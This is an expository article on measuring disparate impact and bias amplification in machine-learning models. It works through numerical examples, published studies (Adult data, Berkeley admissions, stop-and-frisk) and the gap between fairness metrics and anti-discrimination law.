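A model whose error rates differ between groups can create a disparity that is absent from the labels. If half of each group has a favourable label, and the model gives a favourable output to 80 per cent of these people in one group and 60 per cent in the other, and to 10 per cent of the remaining people in both, the output rates are 0.45 and 0.35. Aghaei and colleagues give the example of a system for detecting breast cancer that misses the disease more often in black patients than in white ones. Even if the training data recorded every case correctly, the system would wrongly recommend no treatment more often for black patients.

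Researchers call it bias amplification when the gap in a model's outputs is larger than the gap in the data. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE the Gap*, derive the difference exactly. Let FP be the share of a group that wrongly gets a favourable output and FN the share that wrongly gets an unfavourable one. Each group's output rate is its label rate plus FP minus FN, so for a reference group 1 and a comparison group 2,

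output gap − label gap = (FP₁ − FP₂) + (FN₂ − FN₁).

Both shares are fractions of the whole group, not of the people with a particular label. In the table below, the label rates are again 0.5 and 0.3. The first model has the equal error rates from the earlier example. The second model has the same error rates in group 1, but in group 2 its true positive rate is 0.6 and its false positive rate is 0.05.

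| Model | Output rates | FP | FN | Output gap − label gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal error rates | 0.45 and 0.31 | 0.05 and 0.07 | 0.10 and 0.06 | −0.06 |
| Unequal error rates | 0.45 and 0.215 | 0.05 and 0.035 | 0.10 and 0.12 | +0.035 |

One reason a model can amplify a disparity in its labels is that it usually has to choose a single output for each person. Suppose its features contain no relevant information except which group someone belongs to, and 60 per cent of one group and 40 per cent of the other have favourable labels. The most accurate prediction is favourable for everyone in the first group and unfavourable for everyone in the second, which widens the gap from 20 percentage points to 100. If the rates were 45 and 25 per cent, the most accurate prediction would be unfavourable for everyone, and the gap would disappear.

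Real models have better features, but the cut-off still matters. Barach (2026), in *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, trained a logistic regression on the Adult income data as a stand-in for a system that screens job applicants. It used education, working hours and type of employment, together with sex, race and whether the person was over 40. The model gave a favourable output to about 18 per cent of men and 1.4 per cent of women, whereas 30.4 and 10.9 per cent had high incomes:

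| | Rate difference | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Labels | 0.195 | 0.36 |
| Model outputs | 0.170 | 0.078 |

The model slightly reduced the disparity as measured by the difference, but made it far worse as measured by the ratio. The fall in the ratio shows that the error rates were unequal between the groups. If the error rates are equal and the model is more likely to give a favourable output to people with favourable labels, its false positives can only pull the ratio towards 1. Only 1.4 per cent of all women received a favourable output, so at most about 13 per cent of the high-earning women can have received one. On data about reoffending in Florida, the disparity was larger in the model's outputs than in the labels by both measures. The favourable rates in the data were 60.9 per cent for white defendants and 47.7 per cent for black defendants, a difference of 0.13, while the difference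 in the model's outputs was 0.27.

Barach then reversed every decision on the Adult data that would have been different if the model had treated sex, race and age as the same for everyone. The impact ratio for sex rose from 0.078 to 0.449, but stayed well below 0.8 because education and working hours also differ between men and women. The reversals changed 8.0 per cent of all decisions, with only 0.9 per cent going from rejection to acceptance and the rest from acceptance to rejection. Most of the improvement in the ratio came from rejecting people the model had accepted, which must have cut the acceptance rate by about half, from 12.8 per cent to under 7.

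### Rare cases in small groups

A shortage of examples can also amplify a disparity. Wang, Wu and colleagues studied models that mark written answers to California school science tests. Only 3.76 per cent of the answers by students who were still learning English had high scores, and these high-scoring answers made up less than 1 per cent of all answers. Training normally minimises the average error over all examples, so a group's influence on the model is proportional to its share of the data. The models therefore learned what a good answer looks like almost entirely from fluent students, and tended to mark down English learners who knew as much science but wrote differently. In the formula, this raises FN among English learners and widens the gap.

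They tried to correct the under-marking of English learners by adding training examples. A language model rewrote fluent students' high-scoring answers in the style of English learners, keeping the content, and a second model discarded any that did not look like a real student's work. Adding these examples reduced the under-marking about as much as adding real answers from English learners did, without making the scoring worse overall.

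*When majority rules, minority loses* (Bachoc, Boustany and colleagues, 2025) analyses the same problem theoretically. It shows that when one group is much larger than another, a model trained on both can end up very close to one that has learned only the majority's characteristics. It also derives a minimum amount of extra training the model needs to get past this stage, so stopping early can be especially harmful to the minority.

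### Measuring amplification

How researchers measure amplification affects whether they find any. Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, re-examined a popular measure from 2017 that is based on each group's share of the people with a given label. In the photographs they studied, there were about two and a half times as many men as women, and 56 per cent of the people pictured with ovens were men. The measure therefore classed ovens as associated with men, although men were less likely than women to appear with one. When a model exaggerated the real association between women and ovens, the measure showed a reduction in bias. This is the same error as judging the hiring company by group A's share of its office jobs.

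Their own measure starts from each group's rate of a label, and it separates two kinds of mistake: predicting an oven because the picture shows a woman, and predicting a woman because it shows an oven. In the 2017 results, the share of men among the people the model linked with keyboards rose from 70 to 83 per cent. The model's mistake was to predict "man" too often in pictures with keyboards. It predicted keyboards too rarely in pictures of men, although the rise had looked like a stereotype about technology.

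The cut-off had a large effect here too. The model had predicted "man" for 75.6 per cent of the images, compared with a true figure of 71.2 per cent. When Wang and Russakovsky moved the cut-off so that the model predicted men at the true rate, the amplification score fell from 0.040 to 0.001. The method designed in 2017 to reduce amplification had lowered the score only to 0.021.

A perfectly accurate model has zero amplification, however unequal the labels are. Wang and Russakovsky acknowledge that the measure is therefore poorly suited to deciding how to distribute resources, because it treats the pattern in the data as the target. A model can have a disparate impact without any amplification. For example, one that copied the company's 1,000 decisions exactly would have a DIDI of 0.80 and zero amplification.

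### Whether the features allow disparate impact

Feldman and colleagues ask whether the features in a dataset would allow any classifier at all to have an impact ratio of 0.8 or less. A classifier that is not given the protected attribute can treat groups differently only if the other features contain information about that attribute, so they test how well those features predict the group.

They measure this with the balanced error rate, which averages the share of the majority that a predictor mistakes for the minority and the share of the minority it mistakes for the majority. Guessing gives a balanced error rate of 0.5 whatever the sizes of the groups, whereas the ordinary accuracy of guessing can depend on those sizes.

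Their theorem connects the balanced error rate to the four-fifths rule. Let β be the share of the minority that a classifier selects. If the classifier has disparate impact, it selects at least β / 0.8 = 1.25β of the majority. Anyone can turn its decisions into a guess about group membership by guessing "majority" for everyone it selects and "minority" for everyone it rejects. This guess is wrong for a share β of the minority and for at most 1 − 1.25β of the majority, so its balanced error rate is at most

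(β + 1 − 1.25β) / 2 = 1/2 − β/8.

Conversely, if a predictor of the group has a balanced error rate this low, a classifier that selects everyone the predictor places in the majority has disparate impact.

In the diploma example, 75 per cent of group A and 25 per cent of everyone else had diplomas. Guessing that applicants with diplomas are in A and those without are not is wrong for a quarter of each group, so the balanced error rate is 0.25. The company gave office jobs to 20 per cent of the applicants outside A, so β is 0.20 and the threshold is 0.5 − 0.025 = 0.475. The error rate is far below the threshold, so disparate impact is possible with these data. A rule that selected everyone with a diploma would have an impact ratio of 0.25 / 0.75 = 0.33.

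To certify a dataset as safe, an auditor trains the best available predictor of the protected attribute and checks that its balanced error rate is above the threshold. The certificate relies on a near-optimal predictor, since a weak one would miss information that another classifier could use. On three datasets and partly corrected versions of them, the certified data produced hardly any impact ratios below 0.8, and the exceptions were very close to the threshold.

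The test becomes uninformative when the selection rate is low. If β is 0.40, the threshold is 0.45, but if β is 0.02, it is 0.4975. An advantage over guessing of only 0.0025 then counts as a warning, which is too small to distinguish from sampling error. With 100 people in one group and 900 in the other, chance moves a balanced error rate near 0.5 by about 0.026 in either direction.

A low β also limits what a certificate covers. Suppose a dataset passes at β = 0.40 because the best predictor has a balanced error rate of 0.46. A classifier that selects 4 per cent of the majority and nobody from the minority has an impact ratio of 0, but its balanced error rate as a predictor of the group is 0.48. The certificate does not rule out this classifier, because it covers only classifiers that select the minority at a rate of at least β. Feldman and colleagues note that a company can also make its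 practices harder to detect by interviewing many minority applicants without hiring them, which lowers β.

The same information about groups allows a model to learn bias from its labels without seeing the protected attribute. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) gives a formula for this. Suppose that the labels favour men by 2b points over women with the same merits. If a model trains on these labels, its scores for a male-looking and a female-looking version of the same application differ by

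2b × (πₘ − π_f),

plus any difference that would remain with correct labels. Here πₘ and π_f are the probabilities, judging from the features, that each version comes from a man. If the labels favour men by 10 points and the probabilities are 0.9 and 0.2, the model passes on 7 of the 10 points. If nothing in an application hints at sex, the probabilities are equal and it passes on none.

### Repairing the features

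When a dataset fails the test, Feldman and colleagues change its features and leave its labels alone. For each numerical feature, they rank each person within that person's group and replace the value with the median of the groups' values at that rank. In an invented example, women's test scores average 550 with a standard deviation of 100, and men's average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both get a repaired score of 625. The repair preserves each person's rank within their group and gives the two groups the same distribution of scores.

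With one feature, nobody can tell the groups apart after the repair. With several, Feldman and colleagues repair each feature separately, so combinations of features may still differ between the groups. If test scores and experience rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other, a model can still use the pair to guess the group. The method also needs features with a natural order, so it cannot repair one such as occupation.

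They measured how well a model could still predict the original labels after the repair, using one minus the balanced error rate, on which 50 per cent is no better than guessing. On the Adult data, with sex as the protected attribute, a full repair reduced this score from about 74 to 72 per cent. On the German Credit data, with age divided at 25, it fell from about 72 to 50 per cent. The repaired credit data met the four-fifths rule, but the model could no longer predict who was a good credit risk.

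Users can also move each value only part of the way to the median, which keeps more accuracy but reduces disparity less. Repairing the Adult data for sex and race together lowered accuracy only a little more than repairing it for whichever of the two lowered accuracy more on its own. Feldman and colleagues thought this was partly because the dataset is large enough for every combination of sex and race to have many members.

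### Evidence from photographs of faces

The repair experiments began with disparities that the datasets already had. Researchers can see more clearly how much of a disparity carries over to a model if they create the disparity themselves. *Less can be more* (Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues, 2024) did this with AffectNet, a collection of face photographs labelled by emotion. The researchers first balanced the numbers of women and men for every emotion, then created training sets of equal size with different kinds of imbalance. They tested each model on the same 3,488 photographs and compared its recall for women and men, where recall is the share of faces with a given emotion that the model recognised.

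Removing one sex from the training data had a surprisingly small effect. With no women, recall was on average 0.06 lower for women than for men, and with no men, it was 0.07 lower for men. The largest of these gaps was 0.24, for angry women. Skewing the sex ratio within a single emotion produced much larger gaps. When all the angry faces in training were men and the other emotions stayed balanced, recall for anger was 0.44 lower for women. For neutral faces, recall was 0.69 lower for women when all the examples were men, and 0.76 lower for men when all were women.

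A likely reason is that a model can use sex to improve its predictions only if sex is associated with a label. If every face in the training data is male, sex doesn't help predict the emotion, and the model can apply most of what it learns about men's expressions to women. If all the angry faces are male but the other faces include women, the model can learn that women are not angry. A disparity in the labels therefore also makes the error rates unequal, so both assumptions of Proposition 2.1 fail.

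*Biased Heritage* extended the experiment to race and to 198 pairs of datasets and models. Across these pairs, Cramér's V in the training data had a rank correlation of 0.7 with the gap between groups in the models' outputs, while measures of how unevenly the groups were represented had correlations close to zero. But when only representation varied, models trained on the most uneven mixes tended to have the largest gaps in recall.

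V was not always highest for the most damaging datasets. Skewing anger and sadness in opposite directions generally affected the models more than skewing happiness alone, but V was higher for happiness. Happy faces are nearly half of AffectNet, so skewing them changes many more counts in the table. The skewed training data also made the models less accurate overall, which suggests that correcting a dataset's disparity need not reduce accuracy if the people the model will be used on do not have the same disparity. The sex and race labels were again a model's estimates, so some were wrong.

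### Loans, and a ratio that reached parity

Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, tested a common way to correct a model after training. The tool, from the open-source toolkit Fairlearn, leaves the model unchanged and chooses a separate cut-off for each group's scores. Narla applied it in eight evaluations, including reoffending, income, bar exams, lending and health care, and recorded the largest difference between any two groups' output rates before and after the correction.

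The tool worked well on data about law students, where it raised the ratio of minority to majority students' predicted bar exam pass rates from 0.643 to 0.957. Across all the datasets and models, it reduced the difference between groups in 9 of the 14 cases that started above 0.2, but increased it in 3 of the 4 that started below 0.05. Most of the failures among the 14 large differences came from very small groups, because the measure compares the most extreme groups whatever their size. The test data on reoffending, for example, included one Native American defendant and seven Asian defendants. When only groups of at least 30 people are counted, the tool reduced the difference in 13 of the 14 cases.

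In a set of loans from Lending Club, a US online lender, about 20 per cent of borrowers defaulted, and the quarter with the lowest incomes defaulted 1.44 times as often as the quarter with the highest. A gradient boosting model predicted default 2.78 times as often for the lowest quarter as for the highest. Here a high ratio is bad for the poorer group, because default is an unfavourable outcome.

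As on the Adult data, the ratio exaggerates the change because the model rarely predicted default. It did so for under 4 per cent of borrowers in every quarter, and the largest difference between income groups was 2.4 percentage points. In the real outcomes, the average default rate was 20 per cent, so a ratio of 1.44 implies a difference of roughly 7 points.

The tool brought the ratio down to 0.97, close to parity, but only by raising the predicted default rate to about 40 per cent in every income quarter, twice the real rate. Poorer borrowers were no longer much more likely than richer ones to be flagged, but their chance of being flagged had risen about tenfold. The largest difference between groups fell only from 2.4 to 1.8 points. On a set of agricultural business loans, the ratio between partnerships and corporations moved from 0.65 to 1.04, but the difference across all business types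 rose from 0.9 to 3.1 points. The predicted default rate rose from about 2 per cent to between 16 and 19 per cent, against a real rate of 5 per cent.

The fairness constraint may not be responsible for all of the increase. The original models used a standard cut-off, while the tool set cut-offs to maximise balanced accuracy. This measure gives defaulters as a group the same weight as the much larger group of people who repay, which alone would make a model predict more defaults. Narla did not separate the two effects by testing a model with the new objective and no fairness constraint.

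## When a measured disparity is evidence of discrimination

An impact ratio of 0.50 or a DIDI of 0.80 is a fact about a set of records. To conclude from it that an employer, a university or a police force has discriminated, an analyst needs four more claims:

1. The labels record the decisions in question.
2. The records cover the people whom those decisions affected.
3. No legitimate factor explains the gap.
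4. A gap of this size is what the law forbids.

The arithmetic can be right even if one of these is false. The gap also has to be too large to be explained by chance, which is tested separately for statistical significance.

### What the labels record

In the hiring data, "no offer" seems to mean that the company turned someone down. Suppose that 20 of the 60 people in group C with that label withdrew before the company decided. Leaving them out raises the share of C with office jobs from 0.20 to 0.25 and lowers the DIDI from 0.80 to 0.60. Whether to leave them out depends on why they withdrew. If they found better jobs, the company did not refuse them. If the company took three months to reply to them, or an interviewer insulted them, an auditor should count the withdrawals as part of the hiring process.

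Some labels record a process other than the decisions being examined for discrimination. For example, a disparity in the incomes in the Adult data is not evidence that a bank training a model on that data has discriminated.

The measured gap also depends on the cut-off. The Adult label shows only whether someone earned more than $50,000, so nobody can work out from it what the gap would be at another figure. Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021), in *Retiring Adult*, traced the records to a supplement to the US Census Bureau's Current Population Survey and rebuilt almost the same dataset with the actual incomes. The median income was $26,000. About 24 per cent of the whole population earned more than $50,000, but only about 12 per cent of black people and 11 per cent of women did.

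Ding and colleagues then moved the cut-off between $6,000 and about $70,000 and trained a model at each value. The gap between the groups' rates of favourable outputs varied substantially, and so did the accuracy lost by closing it. Equalising the rates reduced accuracy much more near $25,000 than near $50,000. They concluded that the usual $50,000 cut-off often understates the problem. That cut-off also makes models seem unusually good at predicting for disadvantaged groups. A logistic regression classified about 85 per cent of people correctly overall, but about 91.4 per cent of black people and 92.7 per cent of women, because "under $50,000" is nearly always the right answer for them.

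Those gaps are in the outputs of models, but a cut-off changes the gap in the labels as well. Suppose that two groups of the same size take a test. Their scores follow normal distributions with averages of 50 and 45 and a standard deviation of 10 points:

| Pass mark | Pass rates | Impact ratio | DIDI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 84% and 69% | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| 50 | 50% and 31% | 0.62 | 0.38 |
| 60 | 16% and 7% | 0.42 | 0.18 |
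| 70 | 2.3% and 0.6% | 0.27 | 0.03 |

With the same scores, raising the pass mark from 40 to 70 takes the ratio from just meeting the four-fifths rule to very low, while the DIDI falls almost to zero. If an employer set the pass mark, its applicants faced the gap at that mark. But when a researcher chose the mark afterwards, as with the Adult dataset, the gap depends partly on that choice and is worth calculating at several marks.

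### Who is in the records

The hiring data contain only people who applied. Suppose a company advertises a job that requires a diploma, so nobody without one applies. Of the 600 people in group A who want the job, 450 have a diploma, and of the 400 in the other groups, 100 do. The company hires 40 per cent of the applicants from each side, 180 and 40 people. In its records, the impact ratio is 1 and the DIDI is 0. But among everyone who wanted the job, the hiring rates are 0.30 and 0.10, a ratio of 0.33.

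The US Supreme Court dealt with this problem in *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977). Alabama required its prison guards to be at least 5 feet 2 inches tall and to weigh at least 120 pounds. Nationally, the two requirements together excluded more than 40 per cent of women and less than 1 per cent of men. The state argued that the claimants should have used figures for actual applicants instead. The Court disagreed, because people who knew they were too small might not have applied.

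General population figures are also flawed, since most people do not want a given job and many could not do it. The result can also depend on the area an analyst includes, as *Hazelwood* showed. According to Watkins and Chen, some claims have failed in court because the claimants chose too broad a population, but courts have not always rejected general population figures.

Dataset compilers can also exclude some of the people affected. Ding and colleagues built a successor to Adult from a much larger census survey, keeping only people over 16 who worked at least an hour a week and had an income of at least $100. They meant it for testing prediction methods, not for studying inequality, and the filter is reasonable for that purpose, but it removes everyone without work. Suppose that 90 of 100 people in one group have jobs and 60 of 100 in another, and that 30 per cent of the workers in each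 group have high incomes, while nobody without a job does. There is no disparate impact in the filtered records, but among all 200 people the high-income rates are 0.27 and 0.18, a ratio of 0.67.

Ding and colleagues trained a model on one state's data and adjusted it to give white and black people favourable outputs at equal rates, but the rates were not reliably equal in other states. A national figure is therefore weak evidence about an employer that recruits in only one place.

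### Gaps that another factor explains

Suppose that a university has two departments. Engineering admits 60 per cent of its applicants and English admits 20 per cent, whatever their sex. Men and women apply in opposite proportions:

| | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | 300 | 180 | 100 | 60 |
| English | 100 | 20 | 300 | 60 |
| University | 400 | 200 | 400 | 120 |

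The university admits 50 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women. The impact ratio is 0.60, the rate difference 0.20 and the DIDI 0.40. Yet each department admits men and women at the same rate. A group's overall rate is the average of the departments' rates, weighted by the share of the group that applies to each. That is 0.75 × 0.60 + 0.25 × 0.20 = 0.50 for men and 0.25 × 0.60 + 0.75 × 0.20 = 0.30 for women.

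Kamiran, Žliobaitė and Calders proposed a way to split such a gap into explained and unexplained parts. In the version that *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (2023) gives, the explained part is

Σ [P(e | men) − P(e | women)] × P*(e)

where e runs over the values of the explanatory factor, here the departments, and P*(e) is the plain average of men's and women's admission rates at that value. For the two departments this is 0.50 × 0.60 − 0.50 × 0.20 = 0.20, which is the whole gap. If Engineering admitted only 48 of its 100 female applicants, the total gap would be 0.23, of which 0.17 would be explained and 0.06 unexplained. The unexplained part is always an average of the gaps within departments. It can therefore be zero when one department favours men and another favours women.

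The formula works for any factor, so someone has to decide which factors are acceptable. In the same survey's example of monthly salaries, working hours could legitimately explain a difference between men and women, but being recorded as a husband or a wife could not, although it is also correlated with sex.

The university example is a simplified version of a real case. For the autumn of 1973, the graduate school of the University of California, Berkeley, admitted about 44 per cent of 8,442 male applicants and 35 per cent of 4,321 female applicants, an impact ratio of 0.78. Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975) investigated and found that women had tended to apply to the departments that were hardest to get into. These are the figures for the six largest departments, which statisticians have reused ever since:

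| Department | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

Women had a higher admission rate than men in four of the six departments, but a much lower one overall. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox, although *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) points out that it is an ordinary fact about conditional probabilities. By the formula above, department choice explains a gap of 0.178 in men's favour, more than the actual gap of 0.142. The difference of 0.036 is in women's favour, and nearly all of it comes from department A.

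*Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2020) recommends a related measure, conditional demographic disparity, as standard evidence for European courts. It compares a group's share of the successful applicants with its share of the rejected ones, among people who are alike in some chosen respect. In the two-department example, women are 37.5 per cent of those admitted overall and 58 per cent of those rejected. Within Engineering they are 25 per cent of both groups, and within English 75 per cent.

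For the six Berkeley departments, women were 32 per cent of the people admitted and 46 per cent of those rejected. Taking the shares within each department and averaging them, with larger departments counting for more, changes the figures to 42 and 40 per cent. (The table that Wachter and colleagues used has 313 men admitted to department B instead of 353, but correcting this lowers both averages by less than half a point.)

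Wachter and colleagues propose reporting the size of the disparity, without a pass/fail threshold or a significance test, so that a judge can decide whether it matters. They also leave courts to decide which characteristics to hold fixed.

### What the records leave out

Equal admission rates within a department do not prove that it treated women and men alike. The statistician William Kruskal made this objection to Bickel in the 1970s, as Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues (2025) recount in *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data*. He pointed out that something missing from the data, such as an applicant's state of residence, might affect both the choice of department and the chance of admission. Here is an invented department where that happens:

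| | Men applied | Men admitted | Women applied | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State residents | 100 | 50 (50%) | 200 | 80 (40%) |
| Others | 200 | 40 (20%) | 100 | 10 (10%) |
| All | 300 | 90 (30%) | 300 | 90 (30%) |

The department admits women 10 percentage points less often than men with the same residence status. The bottom row does not show this because a larger share of the women are residents, whom the department prefers. If sex and residence both influence which department people choose, men and women can differ in residence within a department even if they do not differ across the university.

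Bhadane and colleagues worked out a test for discrimination that allows for a hidden factor of this kind. For a given department, the test takes the share of all the university's male applicants who applied there and were accepted, and the same share for women, and keeps the larger. It does the same for those who applied there and were rejected, then adds the two results. If an applicant's sex has no direct effect on the decision, the sum cannot exceed 1, because the department would either accept or reject a given person whatever their sex, and so the two shares describe people who do not overlap. A sum above 1 would therefore be evidence of discrimination, provided that the hidden factor is not itself related to sex.

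They drew a million plausible sets of true shares from the data on the six departments, and none broke the limit. They concluded that the fairness of the admissions is "undecidable" from these records, because both fair and unfair decisions could have produced them.

However, these data could not have failed the test. The sum for a department cannot exceed the share of men who applied there plus the share of women who did. The largest such total is 0.12 + 0.32 = 0.44, for department C. Even if all six departments had admitted every man and rejected every woman, the data would have passed. The test can detect discrimination only where a large share of at least one group applies to the same department.

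### Explanations that are themselves in dispute

Another reply is that department choice explains the gap at Berkeley but is itself shaped by outside influences. Bickel and colleagues attributed the gap to earlier stages of education rather than to the admissions committees. They wrote that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards more crowded and less well-funded fields. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) argues that the outcome can still be unfair because of such influences on applicants' choices.

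This reply does not make the admissions committees responsible for what happened at school, but the university also decides how many places each department has. In the two-department example, Engineering has 240 places and English has 80, and each receives 400 applications. If the university gave each department 160 places, both would admit 40 per cent of applicants and the gap would disappear. Comparing admission rates within departments leaves out this decision. There may be good reasons for it, such as the cost of teaching or the demand for engineers, but the university would have to give them.

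The same calculation would show no discrimination in *Griggs*. In the earlier diploma example, the explained part of the gap in office jobs is 0.50 × 0.5 − 0.50 × 0.1 = 0.20, which is the whole difference, as it was with department choice in admissions. But the Supreme Court found the diploma requirement unlawful because it had little to do with doing the job. *A Survey on Bias and Fairness in Machine Learning* (2019) calls explained differences legal and unexplained ones illegal, which is true only if the explanation is legally valid.

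Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, take the *Griggs* point from the legal scholar Ian Ayres and call the mistake included-variable bias. Omitted-variable bias is the opposite mistake of leaving out something relevant. If lenders consider payment history but the data do not record it, a fair lender may seem to discriminate. Adding variables reduces omitted-variable bias but can worsen included-variable bias.

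Their solution is to hold fixed only how well a decision would serve its purpose. They applied it to 2.2 million occasions between 2008 and 2011 when New York police stopped a pedestrian. Officers may frisk someone, meaning pat down their outer clothing, if they think the person has a weapon. The researchers trained a model on the frisks from 2008 and 2009 to estimate the chance of finding a weapon from everything officers had recorded beforehand. They then compared how often police frisked people with the same estimated chance in 2010 and 2011. These are the odds of a frisk compared with those for white pedestrians:

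| What the comparison holds fixed | Black pedestrians | Hispanic pedestrians |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | about 1.7 | about 1.7 |
| Everything recorded before the frisk | about 1.2 | about 1.2 |
| Estimated chance of a weapon | about 2 | 1.9 |
| Estimated chance of a weapon, and location | 2.0 | 1.6 |

Holding everything fixed, including reasons such as "furtive movements", makes the disparity look small because officers recorded these reasons more often for some races, even though they were poor predictors of a weapon. Holding the estimated chance of being armed fixed makes the disparity larger than in the raw figures, because an estimated 2.7 per cent of the white people whom police stopped were armed, compared with 1.5 per cent of the black people and 1.7 per cent of the Hispanic people.

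Jung and colleagues also simulated officers who ignored race but otherwise responded to the recorded circumstances as the real officers did. At the same level of risk, the simulated black and Hispanic pedestrians still had 1.6 and 1.7 times the odds of being frisked that white pedestrians had. An analysis that controls for every recorded variable finds almost no disparity in the simulated data. This result is correct for disparate treatment but greatly understates disparate impact.

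The method relies on the model's estimate of risk, but the police knew things they did not record. Jung and colleagues therefore calculated what would happen if an unrecorded factor tripled both the odds of a frisk and the odds of finding a weapon. Black and Hispanic pedestrians were still more likely to be frisked than equally risky white ones. The records also contain only people whom officers stopped. The lower weapon rates among minorities are some evidence that officers stopped them on weaker grounds, which a comparison of frisks alone would miss.

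The economist Gary Becker proposed a simpler approach, which is to look at how decisions turn out. If a bank's black borrowers repay more often than its white borrowers, the bank may have held them to a higher standard. Jung and colleagues show how this test can wrongly suggest discrimination. Suppose that white applicants have either a 95 or a 50 per cent chance of repaying, and black applicants either a 99 or a 50 per cent chance. A bank that lends to everyone with at least a 90 per cent chance applies the same rule to both groups, but its black borrowers repay more often.

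Even a good estimate of risk may not settle which group fared worse. Officers frisked Hispanic pedestrians more often than black ones among the people least likely to have a weapon, but less often among those most likely to have one. The overall comparison depends on how an analyst averages over the levels of risk, and Jung and colleagues know of no legal ruling on how to do so. The approach also needs a decision with a clear purpose and a measurable result. A frisk has both, but success in university admissions is much harder to define.

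### The four-fifths rule and the legal test

Even if the labels are right, the records are complete and nothing legitimate explains the gap, an impact ratio below 0.8 would still not be a breach of the law. Watkins and Chen distinguish three things called "disparate impact": a body of law, a court's or regulator's finding that someone has broken it, and a number that computer scientists calculate. They argue that the number is part of neither the law nor the finding, and that researchers should stop calling it disparate impact.

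In their account, researchers changed the four-fifths rule when they turned it into a metric. In the Uniform Guidelines, the rule describes what federal agencies will generally regard as evidence in employment cases. The metric turns the rule into a definition, applies it to any yes-or-no decision, and uses the majority group for comparison instead of the group with the highest rate. Feldman and colleagues, who introduced the metric, did note that disparate impact is not itself illegal and that business necessity can excuse it.

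Software tools did not always include that caveat. Watkins and Chen found that Aequitas, an auditing toolkit, applied the range from 0.8 to 1.25 to other measures, including false positive rates. Another toolkit, Audit-AI, described the four-fifths rule as a legal requirement that the EEOC enforces. Fairlearn's developers deliberately left out any threshold, but one user, finding none, took the 80 per cent figure from AIF360.

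The legal test requires several things that the ratio does not measure, including a particular practice that causes the gap. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 54 per cent of black candidates for promotion passed a written exam, compared with 80 per cent of white candidates, a ratio of 0.68. The state then promoted 23 per cent of the black candidates and 13.5 per cent of the white ones, a ratio of 1.7. It argued that the final result was what mattered, but the Supreme Court held that this was no defence, because the exam had kept some individuals from competing for promotion. An auditor with only the final labels would have seen a disparity in favour of black candidates.

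The other questions are whether the practice is a business necessity and whether there is a less discriminatory alternative. Watkins and Chen explain that a bank which finds a less discriminatory model while preparing its defence is bound to use it, and then has to assess that model from the beginning. They criticise software that changes a dataset until the ratio passes, because this leaves all of these questions unanswered. Such software could also create a new legal problem if it adjusted individual decisions by race, as *Ricci* shows.

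European law departs even further from a fixed ratio. Wachter and colleagues found that the EU's Court of Justice has set no general threshold and has often asked whether the protected group makes up most of the people disadvantaged. That test can make it harder for a minority to prove its case. If a company with 100 white and 10 black employees makes a decision that harms 10 white employees and all 10 black ones, black employees are only half of the people harmed, even though their rate of harm is 100 per cent and the white rate is 10 per cent. The six-department Berkeley data would not meet the test either, since women were 46 per cent of the rejected applicants. Wachter and colleagues want courts to compare the groups' shares instead. *Formalising Anti-Discrimination Law in Automated Decision Systems* (2024), which deals with UK law, objects that researchers have concentrated on disparities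 in outcomes, when unlawful discrimination is broader and more detailed.

The ratio is still useful as a screen, which needs only to find cases worth examining. An agency with few staff has to choose which employers to investigate, and it can calculate a ratio from a few counts before it knows anything about the job. Watkins and Chen accept that regulators use the four-fifths rule this way outside court, although judges give more weight to significance tests. But it is a mistake to treat a low ratio as proof of discrimination, or a ratio above 0.8 as clearing the employer.

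### The Objective Fairness Index

Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024), in *Facets of Disparate Impact*, try to put the missing legal context into a formula. They start from the principle that a fair and job-related test does not discriminate, even if one group does better on it. Their Objective Fairness Index (OFI) therefore compares what each group received with what its members should have received according to the labels:

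OFI = (FP₁ − FN₁) − (FP₂ − FN₂)

FP is again the share of a group that wrongly gets a favourable output, and FN is the share that wrongly gets an unfavourable one. The OFI is therefore the gap in the outputs minus the gap in the labels, a difference that other researchers call bias amplification.

Briscoe and Gebremedhin illustrate it with a small version of *Ricci*. Six candidates from one group and 18 from another take a promotion exam, and one and seven of them respectively are qualified. If the employer uses the exam, it promotes the qualified candidate from the smaller group, and the seven qualified candidates and one unqualified candidate from the larger one. The impact ratio is 0.38, but the OFI is only −0.06. If the employer throws out the exam and promotes nobody, the groups have equal rates, but the OFI is 0.22 because the larger group had more qualified people to lose out. The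 Supreme Court also ruled against the employer that threw out its exam, so the OFI fits the judgment better than the ratio does. (One sentence in the paper has the ratio's results the wrong way round, but its table is correct.)

However, Briscoe and Gebremedhin suggest treating values between −0.3 and 0.3 as no bias, and 0.22 falls within that range. They derived the 0.3 limit from the standard deviation of the index over all possible combinations of correct and incorrect outputs. They call it an upper bound and recommend a smaller limit, chosen by the user, where a model should do better.

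The OFI can also reveal a disadvantage that the ratio misses. Briscoe and Gebremedhin trained a simple model to predict employment from census data on 393,236 people in Georgia. The model gave Pacific Islanders favourable predictions at a higher rate than seven of the eight groups they were compared with. But the OFI showed them at a disadvantage relative to six of the eight, which means the model understated their employment relative to those six groups.

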